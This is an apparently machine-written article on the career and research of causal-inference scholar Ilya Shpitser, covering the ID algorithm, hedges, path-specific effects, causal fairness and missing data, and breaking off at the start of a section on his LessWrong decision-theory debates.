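# Ilya Shpitser: his career, his research on causal inference, and his public arguments about decision theory and AI

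## Doctoral work with Judea Pearl: when data can reveal a causal effect

Ilya Shpitser is a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University who works on causal inference, the study of how to learn what effect an action would have, often from data in which nobody controlled the action. In his doctoral research, he studied whether the data researchers can observe, combined with the assumptions they are willing to make, are enough to determine such an effect, a question that comes before estimating it. He has also argued for years about decision theory, statistics and the risks of AI on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality and artificial intelligence.

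According to the vita in his 2008 dissertation, *Complete Identification Methods for Causal Inference*, Shpitser earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from Berkeley in 1999, worked for about two years as a software engineer in the San Francisco area, and then earned a master's degree (2005) and a doctorate (2008) in computer science from UCLA. Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern graphical theory of causation, chaired his committee. In the acknowledgments, Shpitser credits AI researcher Stuart Russell's group with introducing him to research and thanks Jin Tian "for blazing a trail which made this thesis possible". Tian's 2002 UCLA dissertation contained the algorithm that Shpitser later simplified.

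### Causal graphs, confounding and do(a)

Pearl's framework starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from A to B means that A may directly affect B. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable. A variable's parents (the variables with arrows into it) and unrecorded background influences together determine its value. A missing arrow is a stronger assumption than an arrow, because it rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows one.

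Suppose A is a drug, Y is recovery and C is the severity of the illness. Half of the patients are severe cases. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The drug raises the recovery rate from 40% to 50% in severe cases and from 80% to 90% in mild ones. A researcher who ignores severity will find that 58% of treated patients recover, compared with 72% of untreated patients, and will conclude that a helpful drug does harm. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of treatment and outcome that makes the two correlate even where the treatment has no effect.

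Pearl writes do(a) for setting A to the value a from outside, regardless of what would normally have determined it. On the graph, this deletes every arrow into A and leaves the other mechanisms alone. So p(y | a) describes the patients who happened to take the drug, and p(y | do(a)) describes what would happen if everyone took it. When C is the only confounder and the researchers have measured it, the adjustment formula connects the two:

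$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_c p(y \mid a, c)\, p(c)$$

The formula weights each severity group by its share of the whole population, while the naive comparison weights it by its share of the treated. In the example, the formula gives 70% recovery with the drug and 60% without it. The formula is the one-treatment case of James Robins's g-formula, which also covers treatments given over time.

C can also be a set of variables. It must block every back-door path (a path between A and Y that begins with an arrow into A) and contain nothing that A affects. Conditioning on a variable blocks a path on which that variable is an intermediate link or a common cause. But a path through a common effect is already blocked, and conditioning on the common effect opens it.

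Identification means showing that the observed distribution and the assumed graph together determine a causal quantity. Formally, the effect p(y | do(a)) is identifiable if any two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution also agree on p(y | do(a)). Sample size does not affect whether an effect is identifiable, because the definition assumes the observed distribution is known exactly.

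### An effect that no amount of data can settle

Suppose the graph A → Y also has a hidden common cause U of both variables. U is a fair coin, and A always equals U. In the direct model, Y equals A, while in the coin model, Y equals U. In both models A and Y always agree, and each is 1 half the time, so the observed distribution is the same. If someone intervenes to set A to 1, Y is certain to be 1 in the direct model but has probability 0.5 of being 1 in the coin model, because U is still a fair coin and no longer determines A. Both models are consistent with the graph, so no formula that uses only the observed distribution can give the right answer for both.

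The same trouble can arise without perfect agreement between A and Y, even when every combination of their values is observed. Shpitser and Pearl (2008) give an example in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*. In their first model Y is 1 exactly when A and U differ, and in its rival Y is always 0. In both models, they then overwrite Y with a 1 at random half of the time. The observed A and Y now behave like two independent fair coins, so each combination occurs a quarter of the time. Yet setting A from outside makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.75 in the first model and 0.5 in the rival.

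A causal effect can sometimes be computed from data even when a hidden confounder U affects both the treatment A and the outcome Y. Pearl had shown in the 1990s, with what he called the front-door criterion, that this is possible if A affects Y only through a measured variable W, so that the graph contains A → W → Y, and U does not affect W. Researchers had by then collected a number of such sufficient conditions, but they lacked a procedure that would determine, for every graph, whether an effect could be computed.

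### The ID algorithm

Shpitser and Pearl, in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (2006), supplied one. Their ID algorithm takes a graph, an observed distribution, a set of treatments and a set of outcomes, and returns either a formula for the effect or a report of failure. It works by swapping the problem for smaller ones:

1. Drop every variable that has no directed path to the outcome, by averaging it out of the distribution. If no treatment remains after this, the answer is simply the observed distribution of the outcome.
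2. Look for variables that can no longer influence the outcome once the treatments are set, and treat those as set from outside too. This changes nothing in the answer and simplifies the graph.
3. Remove the treatments and split what remains into groups, putting two variables together when a chain of hidden common causes connects them. The effect is then a product with one term per group, summed over the variables that are neither treatments nor outcomes. Each term is the distribution of its group when everything outside the group is set by intervention.
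4. Solve each term. If no hidden common cause ties the group to a treatment, ordinary conditional probabilities suffice. If the group belongs to a larger connected group that contains some of the treatments, condition on the treatments outside the larger group, cut the graph down to that larger group, and start again.
5. Report failure if the larger group turns out to be the entire remaining graph and there is nothing left to drop. Otherwise multiply the terms together and sum.

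On the front-door graph the run is short. Both A and W affect Y, so nothing drops out at the start. Removing A leaves W → Y with no hidden cause connecting them, which makes two groups, {W} and {Y}:

$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_w p(w \mid do(a, y))\; p(y \mid do(a, w))$$

In the term for W, the outcome Y can be dropped because it is downstream of W. This leaves A → W with no confounding, so the term equals p(w | a).

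The term for Y takes more work, because U connects Y to A and the larger group is {A, Y}. W lies outside it. Conditioning on W = w gives a distribution p(a′) p(y | a′, w) over the treatment and the outcome, where a′ runs over all values the treatment naturally takes. The graph cut down to A and Y has no arrow from A to Y, since the whole influence of A ran through W. So A has no directed path to the outcome any more, and the algorithm averages it out. Recombining gives the front-door formula:

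$$p(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_w p(w \mid a) \sum_{a'} p(y \mid a', w)\, p(a')$$

The inner sum uses the natural variation in the treatment to adjust for the hidden cause U. Among people with A = a′ and W = w, the outcome depends on w and U. In this group, U has the distribution p(u | a′), because W depends on A alone and adds no further information about U. Averaging over a′ turns p(u | a′) back into p(u), the distribution of U in the whole population.

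Without W, the algorithm fails, as it must, given the coin models. The group {Y} is contained in {A, Y}, which is now the whole graph, and A affects Y, so no variable can be dropped.

*When does the ID algorithm fail?* (Shpitser, 2023) presents a newer form of the procedure that solves each term by "fixing" the other variables one at a time. A variable is fixable if no other variable is both downstream of it and connected to it by a chain of hidden common causes. Fixing it deletes the edges that point into it. To isolate Y in the front-door graph, we can't fix A first, because Y is downstream of A and shares U with it. But W is fixable, and fixing it deletes the edge from A to W. Y is then no longer downstream of A, so A becomes fixable too. Because fixing only removes edges, a fixable variable stays fixable, and a program that fixes whatever it can next never has to backtrack. The search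 therefore runs in polynomial time.

Research on the ID algorithm continues. *On the trajectories of the ID algorithm* (2026) works out the orders in which its original seven lines can run. For instance, the line that sets irrelevant variables from outside runs at most once along any chain of subproblems, and only at the first or second step. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) starts with a graph in which an effect is unidentifiable and runs ID repeatedly on altered versions of the graph to find the edges where a refinement would make the effect identifiable.

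### Completeness, and who proved it

Shpitser and Pearl proved that ID is complete, meaning that it finds a formula for the causal effect whenever one exists. Each time it fails, there are two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution but different causal effects, so no other method could determine the effect from the same inputs.

The same work proved a conjecture about Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(). One rule adds or deletes an observation, another exchanges an action for an observation, and the last adds or deletes an action. Each applies only under a condition that one can check on the graph. The exchange rule, for example, allows z in place of do(z) where no open back-door path leads from Z to the outcome. Pearl had proved that the rules never lead to a wrong answer and had conjectured that they suffice for every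 identifiable effect. This follows quickly from ID, because the algorithm finds every identifiable effect and each of its lines amounts to a sequence of rule applications. In practice ID is more convenient, because someone using the rules alone has to work out which to apply and in what order.

Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta of the University of South Carolina independently reached the same conclusion as Shpitser and Pearl in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete* (2006; online 2012). They started from their own complete algorithm, also built on Tian and Pearl's work, and derived its two main lemmas from the do-calculus. They also showed that the rule about observations follows from the other two. They write that they had only recently learned of Shpitser and Pearl's proof, which they describe as having some minor technical limitations, and that their own applies to causal graphs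 in general. Shpitser and Pearl acknowledged the independent derivation in 2008.

### Hedges, and the correction of 2023

The completeness proof uses a structure that Shpitser and Pearl named the hedge. It consists of a set of variables F and a smaller set F′ inside it. In each set, hidden common causes connect the variables into one piece, and, after deleting arrows if necessary, each variable has at most one outgoing arrow. The arrows in both sets lead to the same end points. The pair is a hedge for p(y | do(a)) if F contains at least one treatment, F′ contains none, and the end points influence the outcome by routes that avoid the treatments. The smallest example is {Y} inside {A, Y}, in the graph with the coin. The name comes from gardening, because F′ grows new branches to become F and the intervention trims them.

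A parity argument explains why observed data can't reveal a causal effect when there is a hedge. Suppose every hidden cause is a fair coin with two children, and every variable in F is 0 or 1 according to whether its parents sum to an even or an odd number. Each coin then affects the end points along exactly two routes, which cancel out, so the end points always have an even sum. In a second model, the variables in F′ ignore any parents outside F′. The coins inside F′ still cancel out, and the observed distribution is the same. Intervening on the treatments cuts one of the two routes for some coin. The end points then have an odd sum half of the time in the first model, but never in the second.

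So a hedge for an effect makes that effect unidentifiable. The papers of 2006 and 2008 went further and stated a "hedge criterion": an effect is identifiable if and only if the graph contains no hedge for any subset of its treatments and any subset of its outcomes. In the 2023 note Shpitser reports that this is wrong as stated, and thanks Ema Perkovic for bringing him a counterexample. It has two treatments, A₁ and A₂, a covariate W and an outcome Y. The effect of A₂ alone is not identifiable, because {W, Y} and {A₂, W, Y} form a hedge. The joint effect of A₁ and A₂ is identifiable all the same:

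$$p(y \mid do(a_1, a_2)) = \frac{\sum_w p(y, a_2 \mid a_1, w)\, p(w)}{\sum_w p(a_2 \mid a_1, w)\, p(w)}$$

One such graph has the arrows W → A₁ → Y and A₂ → Y, a hidden common cause of W and A₂, and another of W and Y. If only A₂ is set, W can still influence Y through A₁, and W's hidden common causes confound A₂ with Y. Setting A₁ as well stops W from influencing Y, so this confounding no longer matters. The old criterion still counts the hedge for A₂ against the joint effect of A₁ and A₂.

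The correction is to drop the subsets. ID fails exactly when the graph contains a hedge for the effect's full set of treatments and outcomes. The algorithm itself was always sound and complete, so nobody who ran it got a wrong result. But the published criterion was too strict, so anyone who applied it by hand could have judged an identifiable effect to be unidentifiable, though never the reverse.

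### Evidence and counterfactuals

Doctors usually want to know how a treatment affects particular kinds of patients, not everybody. They choose a drug after seeing test results, then choose again after seeing how the patient responds. Evaluating such a policy from hospital records requires effects of the form p(y | do(a), z), where z is evidence about the patient. In *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2006; online 2012), Shpitser and Pearl extended the theory to these conditional effects.

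Conditioning on evidence can make a causal effect identifiable or prevent it from being identified. In the graph A → Z → Y with a hidden common cause of A and Z, the effect of A on Y is not identifiable. But once Z is known, A makes no further difference to Y, and the conditional effect is p(y | z). If Z is instead a common effect of A and Y, the unconditional effect is p(y), and conditioning on Z can make the effect unidentifiable. Their algorithm, IDC, converts evidence into actions wherever the exchange rule of the do-calculus allows it, runs ID on the outcome together with the remaining evidence, and divides to get the conditional effect. They proved it complete, and showed that an earlier algorithm of Tian's for the same task could return a formula for an effect that is not identifiable. This paper's graphical criterion also uses the old subset wording, and it reduces to the faulty hedge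 criterion when there is no evidence.

According to his speaker profile on VideoLectures, Shpitser shared the best student paper award at the 2006 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI) for his work on identifying causal effects. His dissertation lists only one paper from that year's conference, the one on conditional effects.

The 2008 paper also covers counterfactuals, such as "I took an aspirin and my headache is gone; would I still have it if I had not?" This question involves two worlds with the same background conditions, one in which the person took the aspirin and one in which they did not. No experiment can put one person in both worlds, so Shpitser and Pearl assumed they had the results of every experiment that one could in principle run on the variables, and asked which counterfactuals those results determine. Their algorithms ID* and IDC*, which are also complete,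 draw a graph of the parallel worlds, merge the variables that must have the same value in each, and then proceed much as ID does.

Even so, experiments cannot determine some ordinary counterfactuals. Suppose half of all patients recover with a treatment and half recover without it. The treatment may do nothing for anyone, or it may cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A randomised trial would give the same results in both cases, because it cannot show how the same patient would have fared both with and without the treatment. Shpitser and Pearl cite a general result that whenever X directly affects Y, no set of experiments on the graph's variables can determine, without further assumptions, how often changing X would change Y.

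### Dependence on the assumed graph

All of these theorems take the graph as given, which is the main limit on their use. Shpitser and Pearl illustrate the need for causal assumptions with smoking and lung cancer, which might correlate because smoking causes cancer or because some people carry genes that predispose them to both. Only the graph distinguishes these explanations, and it has to come from an expert or from experiments.

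If the assumed graph is wrong, the method can give a wrong answer without any warning. Suppose an analyst assumes the front-door graph, but A actually determines Y directly and W is an irrelevant coin flip. The front-door formula then gives p(y) for every value of a, so the analyst wrongly concludes that A has no effect on Y. The analyst cannot detect the mistake from the data, because a hidden coin flip that set both A and Y would produce the same observations and be consistent with the assumed graph.

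Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2019), call a fully known diagram "arguably a strong assumption in many settings", and work instead from a class of graphs that the data cannot distinguish. Shpitser took up part of this problem in the last results chapter of his dissertation, which covers what he and Pearl called dormant independence. Some graphs imply that two variables that are dependent in the observed data would become independent after an intervention. If the effects of that intervention are identifiable, researchers can check for this independence without intervening, and a failed check may reveal an arrow that the analyst left out of the graph.

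The ID algorithm assumes little about the mechanisms behind the arrows, which can be any functions. So an analyst who assumes they are linear, or who has an instrumental variable (roughly, a source of variation in the treatment that affects the outcome only through the treatment), can sometimes estimate an effect that ID reports as unidentifiable, or at least put bounds on it.

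## Harvard, Southampton and Johns Hopkins: later research, collaborators and students

Shpitser's doctoral theorems assume that the researcher knows the observed distribution exactly. Since finishing his doctorate, he has worked mostly with epidemiologists and statisticians, whose data come from a limited number of patients, many of whom miss appointments or stop taking their pills.

After his doctorate he stayed at UCLA, in Eleazar Eskin's bioinformatics group, where he worked on learning gene regulatory networks (which genes switch which others on or off). By 2011, according to his VideoLectures profile, he was a research fellow in epidemiology at the Harvard School of Public Health. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) gives his next affiliation as the School of Mathematics at the University of Southampton. He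 then joined the computer science department at Johns Hopkins, where he was John C. Malone Assistant Professor by 2017 and later became an associate professor.

In 2017 the American Statistical Association awarded Shpitser its $5,000 Causality in Statistics Education Prize for a master's-level course that teaches both graphs and counterfactuals to students with a machine learning background. The prize began with a donation from Judea Pearl, who also co-chaired the committee that chose Shpitser, his former student (*2017 Causality in Statistics Award Winner Announced*, Amstat News, 2017). Shpitser served on the committee the next year (Amstat News, 2018).

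### Potential outcomes and treatments over time

Epidemiologists usually describe causes with potential outcomes, an approach that Jerzy Neyman introduced in 1923 and Donald Rubin later expanded. Y(a) is the outcome a patient would have if someone set the treatment to a. Each patient has both a Y(1) and a Y(0), and the data show at most one of them. Across patients, Y(a) has the distribution that Pearl writes as p(y | do(a)), so for simple effects the two notations are interchangeable. To show the difference between seeing and doing, Shpitser uses the example of someone who notices that only fast sprinters win Olympic gold medals and decides to wear one to run faster. He thanks the LessWrong community for the example in a footnote.

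Potential outcomes can express questions about several conflicting interventions on the same person, which do() cannot. Graphs make the assumptions easier to judge. An epidemiologist who adjusts for C assumes that Y(a) is independent of A given C, but the plausibility of this is hard to judge from the formula. With a graph, the epidemiologist can check whether C blocks every back-door path.

James Robins, a Harvard epidemiologist, had worked out in the 1980s how to handle treatments given over time. Suppose a doctor prescribes an HIV drug, sees how toxic it is for the patient, and then chooses the second prescription. Toxicity confounds the second treatment, but it is also a consequence of the first. An analyst who ignores it gets a confounded answer, and one who adjusts for it in the ordinary way removes whatever part of the first drug's effect runs through toxicity. Robins's g-formula avoids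 both mistakes. With C for the patient's condition at the start and L for toxicity after the first treatment, it gives

$$E[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{c,l} E[Y \mid a_1,a_2,l,c]\; p(l \mid a_1,c)\; p(c)$$

The weight on each level of toxicity is its probability under the first treatment a₁, not its share of the whole population.

A correct formula can still give a wrong estimate if the regression models used to fill in its probabilities are wrong. Researchers use these models because, with dozens of covariates, most combinations of values are rare or absent in the data. Shpitser describes a case with a hidden confounder where two standard regressions without interaction terms, one linear and one logistic, cannot yield a direct effect of zero even if the true effect is zero, a problem statisticians call the null paradox. In 2012, he and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen, a biostatistician then at Harvard, developed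 an estimator that uses models of the treatment, the mediator and the outcome, and still approaches the right answer if any one of the three is wrong.

### Effects along chosen paths

Certain genetic variants on chromosome 15 make people more likely to smoke and more likely to get lung cancer. Do the variants cause cancer only by making people smoke, or also in some other way? Let A be the variant, M smoking and Y cancer. The question calls for a nested counterfactual, Y(1, M(0)), which is the outcome a person would have with the variant but with the smoking habits they would have had without it. The total effect then splits in two:

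$$\text{direct effect} = E[Y(1, M(0))] - E[Y(0)]$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = E[Y(1)] - E[Y(1, M(0))]$$

A path-specific effect extends this to any chosen set of paths. The treatment takes its active value along the chosen paths and its baseline value along all others. The counterfactual follows the graph by nesting one variable inside another.

Nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)), because it requires the same person to have and not have the variant. If A is as good as randomised, its mean can nevertheless be computed as

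$$E[Y(1, M(0))] = \sum_m E[Y \mid A=1, m]\; p(m \mid A=0)$$

provided that Y(1, m) is independent of M(0). This assumption connects two incompatible worlds, so no experiment can test it in general. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) calls the identification of such effects "a source of much controversy". In *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014) separate two causal models that share the same graph. Robins's model assumes independence only among variables under a single set of interventions, which an ideal randomised trial could check. Pearl's also assumes it across conflicting interventions. Ordinary treatment effects need only Robins's assumptions, but path-specific effects generally need Pearl's.

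Splitting the treatment sometimes avoids the conflict. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, give the example of smoking, which exposes people to both smoke and nicotine. Suppose lung cancer depends only on the smoke, while general health also depends directly on the nicotine. A nicotine patch then gives a person a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's smoke exposure, so the nested counterfactual becomes the outcome of something a doctor could do. Robins, Thomas Richardson and Shpitser develop this idea in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020), where path-specific effects become ordinary interventions on an expanded graph. This approach makes the assumptions testable in principle, but only if the treatment has separable parts.

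Even if one accepts the assumptions across worlds, some path-specific effects cannot be identified. Suppose A affects Z, Z affects both M and Y, and M affects Y. Isolating the path A → Z → Y requires Z to take its value under the active treatment where it affects Y, and its value under the baseline where it affects M. For example, let Z be 0 or 1 with equal probability under either treatment, let M copy Z, and let Y be 1 when Z and M differ and 0 otherwise. The effect along this path is 0 if the treatment changes nobody's Z, and 1 if it flips everybody's. Both possibilities produce the same data in every experiment on these variables.

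Avin, Shpitser and Pearl studied this problem in 2005, and a variable such as Z is now called a recanting witness. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen give a simple test for graphs without hidden variables: the effect must be expressible by choosing a value separately for each arrow. The paths A → Z → Y and A → Z → M → Y share their first arrow, so one can't activate the treatment along only one of them, but the effect of both together is identifiable. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) returns to the two separate effects and notes that estimating them requires stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

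When some variables are hidden, the condition applies to the groups of variables into which the ID algorithm divides a problem. Within each group, the treatment must not take its active value for one variable and its baseline value for another.

### HIV treatment in Nigeria

In *Quantifying an Adherence Path-Specific Effect of Antiretroviral Therapy* (2014; journal version 2017), Miles, Shpitser and colleagues applied this theory to HIV patients in Nigeria. The study covers 48,345 adults who started treatment between June 2004 and November 2010 in a Harvard programme funded by PEPFAR, the US government's AIDS relief programme. Each patient took one of five drug combinations, some of which worked better than others. The researchers wanted to know how much of the difference arose because patients found some combinations easier to take.

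They measured adherence from pharmacy refills and counted a patient as adherent if the pills collected covered at least 95% of the days. The outcome was virologic failure, meaning that the drugs had not suppressed the virus after a year, confirmed by a second test at eighteen months. The last column below gives the estimated risk of failure if everyone took a given combination, relative to the risk if everyone took combination 5.

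| Combination | Share of patients | Adherent in months 7–12 | Virologic failure | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: tenofovir, lamivudine or emtricitabine, efavirenz | 17% | 59% | 5.5% | 0.52 |
| 2: zidovudine, lamivudine, efavirenz | 10% | 53% | 8.0% | 0.72 |
| 3: zidovudine, lamivudine, nevirapine | 46% | 61% | 8.2% | 0.80 |
| 4: stavudine, lamivudine, nevirapine | 8% | 40% | 8.3% | 0.92 |
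| 5: tenofovir, lamivudine or emtricitabine, nevirapine | 19% | 62% | 10.7% | 1 |

Toxicity was the main obstacle. A toxic drug can make patients skip doses and can also affect the virus directly, so toxicity is a recanting witness for the whole effect through adherence. Miles and colleagues therefore estimated a narrower effect, along the path from the drugs to adherence in months 7 to 12 to failure, leaving out whatever ran through toxicity or adherence in the first six months. Write e for the better combination, e′ for the worse one, c₀ for the patient's condition at the start and c₁ for early toxicity and adherence. The key term is

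$$\sum_{c_0,c_1,m} E[Y \mid m, c_1, e', c_0]\; p(m \mid c_1, e, c_0)\; p(c_1 \mid e', c_0)\; p(c_0)$$

Only the adherence term contains e. This is like giving patients the worse drugs but with the pill count and meal rules of the better ones.

Eight of the ten pairwise comparisons gave a statistically significant effect, without correction for the number of tests. In four of them, adherence explained part of the better combination's advantage, including an estimated 10% of combination 1's advantage over combination 2. The other three involve combination 4, and the researchers warn that it has toxicities they did not measure, which could undermine those estimates. In the remaining four significant comparisons, adherence reduced the better combination's advantage. For example, combination 2 beat combination 5 even though its patients had more trouble taking it, and its advantage would have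 been about 10% larger without that trouble.

So adherence, in this narrow sense, explains little of the difference between the drugs. But if early adherence matters most, the chosen path leaves out much of what doctors would want to know. Only 9,931 patients had complete records and 42% had no recorded outcome, so the researchers filled in the missing values statistically. When they used only complete records, the ranking changed. The risk ratio for combination 3 fell from 0.80 to 0.63, while that for combination 2 rose from 0.72 to 0.82.

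The estimates also required three regression models to be correct. Miles, Shpitser, Kanki and others returned to estimating path-specific effects in a 2020 *Biometrika* article, listed on Academic Tree's *Ilya Shpitser, Ph.D*.

### Discrimination as an effect along forbidden paths

Path-specific effects also offer a way to define discrimination. An American appeals court wrote in 1996 that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and everything else been the same. Nabi and Shpitser read this as a nested counterfactual, in which the applicant's gender changes where it directly affects the decision, but their qualifications stay as they would have been with their original gender. More generally, they define discrimination as an effect of a sensitive feature on an outcome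 along forbidden paths. In their example, a construction firm may use a strength test even if men score higher on average, but may not penalise women for having children.

They argue that comparing success rates between groups can miss discrimination. For example, an employer might have equal numbers of male and female applicants, with 99% of the men and 1% of the women having a criminal conviction. The employer hires 6% of men with convictions and 20% of men without, and 1% of women with convictions and 5% of women without. Overall, about 6% of applicants with convictions get a job, compared with 5% of those without, so the employer seems to treat them alike. But if convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. The overall rates hide the penalty for a conviction because nearly all the convicted applicants are men, whom this employer prefers.

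To remove discrimination from a predictive model, they fit it to the data as closely as possible while keeping the forbidden effect within set limits:

$$\max_\alpha\; L(D;\alpha) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \epsilon_l \le g(D) \le \epsilon_u$$

Here L is the likelihood of the data D under a model with parameters α, and g estimates the forbidden effect. The result approximates the closest "fair world" to the real one. New applicants still come from the real world, so the method averages over any of their features whose distributions the constraint may have changed, instead of using the recorded values directly.

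Nabi and Shpitser tried this on two datasets. The first covered defendants in Broward County, Florida, and came from COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They allowed race to affect predictions through prior convictions but not directly. In the unconstrained model, changing a defendant's race from white to black multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3 along the direct path. Limiting this factor to between 0.95 and 1.05 lowered accuracy from 67.8% to 66.4%, while dropping race from the model lowered it to 64.0%.

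They also tried to measure bias in COMPAS itself and got a ratio of 2.1, which they call severely discriminatory. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the software is proprietary and they approximated its scores from prior convictions and demographic data other than race. By their own definition, race has no direct effect on a score computed this way. The ratio describes a wider model they built around the approximation, in which race can still affect the outcome.

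The second dataset has 48,842 records of people's jobs, education and income. They forbade the direct effect of gender on income and any effect through marital status. Along these paths, being male instead of female multiplied the odds of a high income by 3.16. Constraining this ratio to the same range as before cut accuracy from 82% to 72%. Part of that drop occurs because the constrained model averages over marital status, education and occupation instead of using each person's own values. Dropping gender kept accuracy at 82% but did not remove the forbidden path through marital status.

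The constraint works only if the effect is estimated well. In a simulation with a true direct effect of about 3, they used a wrong outcome model and constrained the effect to between −0.5 and 0.5. The constraint appeared to hold, but the effect was still 3.07 when estimated with a method that remains valid if one model is wrong. If the forbidden effect is not identifiable, they reject deleting arrows until it is, which they call "redefining success". They would rather measure the hidden confounder, put bounds on the effect, or constrain a larger set of paths whose effect is identifiable. The last option works only if the effects along the extra paths don't cancel out those along the forbidden ones.

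A more basic objection is that someone has to decide which paths to forbid. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) describes the well-known case of graduate admissions at Berkeley. Women had a lower acceptance rate overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but the gap disappeared within departments. An analysis that treats the path through department as fair finds no discrimination. Someone who thinks the university underfunds the departments women prefer would call the same path unfair, and the data cannot settle the disagreement.

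The choice of which paths to allow can change what fairness means. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) shows that allowing no paths results in statistical parity, roughly equal predictions across groups. Allowing all of them leads to predictive parity, under which a prediction means the same thing for every group. The paper leaves the choice to social consensus and law. Nabi and Shpitser likewise say that the paths depend on the domain. For example, a fitness test may be appropriate for builders but not for accountants. Their method makes a moral judgment explicit and enforces it, but it offers no way to settle disagreements about that judgment.

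### Hidden variables and missing data

Hidden variables can leave traces in the data that ordinary independence tests miss. Take the graph A → B → C → D with a hidden common cause of B and D. It implies that A and C are independent given B. It also implies that the sum

$$\sum_b p(d \mid a,b,c)\; p(b \mid a)$$

does not depend on a. The sum gives the distribution of D when someone sets C to c, and once C is set, A can no longer influence D. This is one of the dormant independences from Shpitser's dissertation, and statisticians call it a Verma constraint.

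Richardson, Robin Evans, Robins and Shpitser built such constraints into a class of statistical models in *Nested Markov properties for acyclic directed mixed graphs* (2017). The graphs for these nested Markov models show only the observed variables and mark hidden common causes with two-headed arrows. The models require the ordinary independences to hold in the original graph and in every graph reachable by repeatedly fixing variables, the operation used in the newer form of the ID algorithm. An analyst can then work on a problem with hidden variables without guessing how many there are or what values they take.

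Shpitser's National Science Foundation grant IIS-1942239 supports this line of work. According to the abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the planned work includes a formalism for hidden variables that captures all such equality constraints, tests of it on electronic health records from Johns Hopkins, and a new course on how to spot misunderstandings of causal claims.

Statisticians still only partly know how to estimate effects efficiently in models with hidden variables. Phung and Shpitser (2026) solve part of this problem in *A Characterization of the Orthocomplement of the Tangent Space*. They study influence functions, which describe how much each observation shifts an estimate and so determine how precise it is in large samples. Knowing all the influence functions for a quantity lets a statistician look for the most precise estimator. Earlier work had characterised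 them for causal graphs without hidden variables, and Phung and Shpitser extend this to any model defined by ordinary conditional independences. They leave out Verma constraints, so their result does not yet cover the full nested models.

Shpitser also treats missing data as a causal problem. Let R be 1 if a clinic recorded a patient's viral load and 0 if not. The true viral load is then a potential outcome, the value the clinic would have recorded if someone had set R to 1. If patients skip the test for recorded reasons, adjusting for those reasons recovers the distribution of viral loads. If they skip it because of the viral load itself, the recorded data alone generally can't determine that distribution, and researchers need further assumptions or another source of data.

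ML Anthology's list of his machine learning papers, *Shpitser, Ilya*, includes two from 2024 on such problems. Zixiao Wang, Amiremad Ghassami and Shpitser combine datasets to handle data in which whether a value is missing depends on the value itself. Trung Phung, Jaron Lee, Shpitser and others study records with too many zeros, where a zero may mean that nothing happened or that the true value is missing. *The Proximal ID Algorithm* (2023), by Shpitser, Zach Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen, is about hidden confounders for which researchers have measured stand-ins.

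### Collaborators and students

Tchetgen Tchetgen has been one of Shpitser's most frequent co-authors since the Harvard years, mainly on mediation and estimation. Robins and Richardson worked with Shpitser on the foundations of counterfactual models and on nested Markov models. Evans, who received his doctorate from the University of Washington in 2011, is now a professor of statistical science at Oxford, according to his university profile.

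Daniel Malinsky was a postdoctoral fellow at Johns Hopkins and then became an assistant professor of biostatistics at Columbia, where his faculty page lists causal discovery and algorithmic fairness among his interests. He wrote *A Potential Outcomes Calculus for Identifying Conditional Path-Specific Effects* (2019) with Shpitser and Richardson. The paper extends Pearl's do-calculus to nested counterfactuals. In 2018, Eli Sherman and Shpitser had worked on the related problem of identifying personalised effects along causal pathways.

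Razieh Nabi was in the Johns Hopkins computer science department when she and Shpitser wrote the fairness paper, and Phung was in the same department for the 2026 work on estimation. Jacob Chen, who works on causal inference from health records, names Shpitser as his doctoral adviser on his personal website. Before coming to Johns Hopkins, Chen wrote an undergraduate thesis at Williams College with Rohit Bhattacharya.

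## Arguments on LessWrong about evidential and causal decision theory

Shpitser has argued at length on LessWrong about what rule people should use to make decisions, such as whether to give a treatment after estimating its effect. AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the forum in 2009, and its members publish essays and vote on each other's comments. Shpitser writes as IlyaShpitser and was active by 2012, when he was debating the nature of causation with Yudkowsky.

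### Two rules for choosing

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would bring about the best outcome. If u(y) is the value of outcome y, the two rules maximise different sums:

$$\text{EDT: } \sum_y u(y)\, p(y \mid a) \qquad\quad \text{CDT: } \sum_y u(y)\, p(y \mid do(a))$$

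The rules can disagree when an act is evidence of something it doesn't cause. In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion makes people likely to smoke and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Under CDT, someone who enjoys smoking should smoke. EDT seems to imply that they should abstain, because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion, even though abstaining can't remove it.

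EDT looks better in Newcomb's problem. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that always holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is $990,000 for taking only the closed box and $11,000 for taking both. CDT recommends taking both, because the money is already in place and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

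### The medical challenge

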